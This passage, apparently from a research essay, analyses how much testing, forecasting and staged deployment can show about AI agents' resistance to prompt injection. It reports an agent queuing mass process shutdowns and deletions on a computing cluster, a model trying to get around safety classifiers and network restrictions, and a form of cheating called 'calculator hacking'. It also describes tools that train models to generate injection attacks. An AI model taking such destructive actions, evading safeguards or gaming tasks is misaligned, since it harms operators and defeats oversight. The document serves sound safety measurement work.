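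No security team can reliably find and block a new attack in 72 seconds. A model ten times as resistant would give the team only 12 minutes. The operator would need an automatic limit, such as software that pauses outgoing mail across the whole fleet when unusually many agents start writing to new recipients. The limit should count messages to all new recipients together, because an attacker could spread the stolen mail over many addresses. If the operator sets the limit too low, a busy morning could stop the service for everyone.

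A single step can also do a great deal of damage. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In a per-step failure rate, this would have counted as one failure, the same as a misspelled file name. A limit on how many machines, files or accounts a single action may change would have limited the damage even if auto mode had missed the commands.

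These limits have to work when the model and its usual safeguards fail. In a few of Rehberger's test runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A fixed cap on payments or messages avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Other industries have limits of this kind alongside their targets for average reliability. Aviation rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. International banking rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25% of its core capital, even if the borrower seems certain to repay. But a limit on the largest loss can't replace a limit on how often losses happen. A fleet that lost 100 mailboxes in one incident every day would stay within a cap of 100 per incident but lose 36,500 in a year.

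## Can that reliability be shown by testing before deployment?

Testing can show that an agent meets the looser budgets from the previous section, but not the strictest ones. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attacks succeed, an agent would have to withstand about 300,000 independent attacks in a row. In Anthropic's best browser result for Claude Opus 5, the agent withstood 1,290 attempts, which are probably as informative as a few hundred independent ones.

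### The rule of three

Suppose that each attack in a test has the same chance p of success and that the attacks are independent. All n attacks then fail with chance (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is about 5% when np = 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean test would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper limit, and the shortcut for finding it is the rule of three:

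95% upper limit after n clean tests ≈ 3/n

The table applies the rule to the earlier budgets, assuming that each test takes four minutes (the average request length in *TraceLab*) and that 1,000 agents run at once.

| Budget | Highest acceptable success rate | Clean tests needed | Time with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible edit | 1 in 10 | 30 | 4 minutes |
| Irreversible payment | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 minutes |
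| Leaked mailbox | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 hours |
| One compromise a year in the invented fleet | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 hours |
| Damage to infrastructure | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2.3 years |

Computing time is a serious obstacle only in the last row. It's much harder to find 300,000 attacks that differ enough to count as separate tests.

An agent that only just meets its target will also nearly always fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of withstanding all 300,000 attacks. To have an 80% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. If one attack succeeds, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 474,000 tests in total to show that the agent meets the target.

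Measuring a low failure rate precisely takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 10 million samples are needed to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

### Counting attempts or scenarios

In auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser test, which had 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 3/1,290, or about 0.23%. But successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 129 independent results, and the limit would be 3/129, or about 2.3%.

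The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would carry as much information as a larger set of linked ones. For S scenarios with m attempts in each, a standard approximation is

effective sample size = S × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario. For the browser test, this gives 1,290 if ρ is 0 and 129 if ρ is 1.

ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, but the results without safeguards offer a rough guide. In those, about 48 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. Even if the successes were spread as evenly as possible across the 11, ρ would be about 0.36. If attempts in auto mode are as strongly correlated, the effective sample size is about 310 and the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%.

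More attempts in the same scenarios soon stop helping. With ρ at 0.36, the effective sample size for 129 scenarios can't exceed about 360, however many attempts the attackers make. An effective sample size of 300,000 would require more than 100,000 different scenarios.

The same calculation applies to two other clean results from the previous section: the Trajectory Labs coding test and the public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant.

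| Clean test | Attempts | Scenarios | Limit if attempts are independent | Limit if only scenarios are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in the browser, auto mode | 1,290 | 129 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Coding agents in auto mode | 720 | 72 | 0.42% | 4.2% |
| Email assistant with Opus 4.6 | 6,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 95% |

The email challenge had the most attempts but covered only one scenario, so it is good evidence about that assistant and the people who attacked it but very weak evidence about a different assistant with different tools.

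Even the limits in the last column may be too low. They depend on the scenarios being a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, but Anthropic selected its 129 scenarios. Scenarios can also share attackers and attack templates. One template in the Gray Swan competition worked in 21 scenarios.

### Thousands of versions of the same attack

For a similar reason, a large collection of attacks can contain few independent tests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studied two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for each success. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

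The researchers then used each collection to train a separate copy of the model to resist attacks. They tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three attack methods that were not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour.

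| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked out of 40, larger collection | Tasks hijacked out of 40, smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 | 6 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the tasks independent. Zorz notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots. The results are good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that more attacks make it worse.

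He and colleagues think that the tools kept finding the same few techniques. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, then measured how well the techniques found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. For both tools, this measure stopped improving early in training. The tools encourage variety but measure it by differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers haven't compared their measure of techniques with human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defence.

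If an agent withstood 7,000 attacks from such a collection, but the attacks used only ten techniques and the agent always responded to a technique in the same way, the effective sample size would be ten. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 30%, rather than the 0.04% that 7,000 independent attacks would give. A developer who reports thousands of failed attacks should therefore also report how many techniques the attacks used.

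### The limits of testing in older fields

In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined whether testing could show that software meets the aviation limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years on 1,000 computers. They concluded that testing can't establish such low rates, even for software with built-in redundancy.

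Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failing, and that all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is then

t/(t + s)

A year without failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another year without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They found that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for the most critical software.

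Self-driving cars have the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

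Developers can copy an agent thousands of times, so they can run tests much faster than a car company can. But their test scenarios contain only what the designers thought of, unlike the real traffic a car meets on a public road. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a number of independent tasks without failure, given the same mix of tasks as in real use. It excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, because those tasks aren't independent.

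### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can save effort by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to correct for the extra testing. This is called importance sampling. If hard inputs make up 1 in 1,000 inputs in real use but half of a test, each failure on a hard input counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Kim and colleagues used it on variations of school arithmetic problems and needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than with random sampling. The method worked because the failures were concentrated. On one type of problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the same fraction, 2/7. The researchers also knew how often each variation should occur, because they had generated the problems. Nobody knows how often each kind of hostile document will occur, or therefore how much each failure should count.

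*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare event happens by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. For example, if 10% of answers pass the first of three levels of severity, and 10% of those that pass each level also pass the next, 1 answer in 1,000 passes all three. The method needed as few as 200 model runs to estimate how often models give extremely long answers. But the prompts came from random combinations of words, and the paper warns that its results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

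### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Their method uses the fact that a query can come close to causing a failure without causing one. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 1,000 tries, a single try will probably look safe, but that query is still more dangerous than one with a chance of 1 in a billion. The method has five steps:

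1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the future ones.
2. Estimate the chance p that each query produces the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of a particular answer.
3. Convert each chance to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
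5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n to forecast the highest chance among n future queries.

Suppose 1 query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000. The method assumes that −ln p falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

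| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest chance for any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |

The main experiments used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some errors were much larger than a factor of ten.

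The method is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem deserves attention, but not to show that an agent meets a strict budget. Jones and colleagues also tested its forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive.

### Rare inputs and adaptive attackers

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same mix as past ones, and that the sample contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 queries, based on the other 30%. This was an easier test, because the forecast covered only a little over twice as many queries as the sample, and both groups came from the same set.

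In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which is a serious weakness. One possible reason is that the sample missed a rare kind of prompt that appears in use. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably include none, while 10 billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a tiny difference between the mix of prompts in testing and in use can make a forecast badly wrong at a large enough scale.

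One proposal is to train the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60. It has been tried only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on the kinds of input used in training.

An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption of a constant mix, because the attacker chooses which text to plant. In the example above, only 1 query in 100,000 has a 13% chance of success. An attacker who tries 100,000 variations in private can plant just the best one, in as many places as possible, and every hostile document then has a 13% chance of success. A new technique could do better still, and no sample of old attacks would contain it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested only attackers who don't adapt.

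### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests before a release more like real use by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to predict how often each would occur after release, then compared the predictions with the actual rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

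The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Its true rate was 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, 21 times as high as the predicted 1.7. The researchers estimated the method's detection threshold for new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also the upper limit that 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour would give.

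OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release. It's better suited to ordinary misbehaviour than to attacks, because past conversations contain few attacks, and only ones that have already been tried. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contained hostile text, 1.3 million conversations would contain about 13 examples. The study also left out traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from business customers.

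### Evidence from use

A company can also release an agent to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The hypothetical fleet from the previous section performs 100 million runs a year and encounters one hostile document per 1,000 runs. The next table shows the upper limits after different periods without a compromise, assuming runs are independent and the operator would notice every compromise.

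| Period without a compromise | Runs | Hostile documents | Limit per run | Limit on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the fleet for a month | 83,000 | 83 | 1 in 28,000 | 3.6% |
| 10% of the fleet for a month | 830,000 | 830 | 1 in 280,000 | 0.36% |
| Whole fleet for a month | 8.3 million | 8,300 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0.036% |
| Whole fleet for a year | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 in 33 million | 0.003% |
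| Whole fleet for three years | 300 million | 300,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% |

The limit per run is easier to obtain than a limit on the attack success rate because it doesn't depend on the share of documents that are hostile. But showing that the fleet has no more than one compromise a year takes three years without a compromise.

A small release is much better at exposing a weak agent than at revealing rare failures. If attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time, running 1% of the fleet would lead to about 26 compromises in the first month. If they succeeded 0.2% of the time, the chance of seeing any compromises that month would be only 15%. However, a small release may attract fewer attackers than the full one, so a first month with few or no compromises can be misleading.

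Incident counts include only the compromises that the operator notices. If it notices 1 in 100, every limit in the table is 100 times too low, and there could have been up to 300 compromises in a year with none known. Noticing 1 in 2 instead would tighten the limits as much as collecting fifty times as many runs, and would do so as soon as the better monitoring started. An operator can estimate the share it notices by planting harmless test instructions in real runs and counting how many it catches.

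Monitoring can also find behaviour that is too rare for most tests to catch. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 1,290 independent attempts would have only a 12% chance of finding even one case.

When failures are linked, a clean record is much weaker evidence of reliability than the number of runs suggests. The linked fleet from the earlier comparison averages one compromise a year, yet it has a 99% chance of a clean year. The operator of such a fleet has to count years instead of runs, and one clean year shows only that the shared trigger occurs no more than about three times a year. Showing that it occurs no more than once a century would take 300 clean years.

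The evidence also goes out of date when the company changes the model. If it replaces the model every three months, each model completes only 25 million runs in the invented fleet, and even no compromises in those runs would leave an upper limit of 12 a year. Evidence about the parts that stay the same, such as a payment cap in ordinary software, can keep building up across models.
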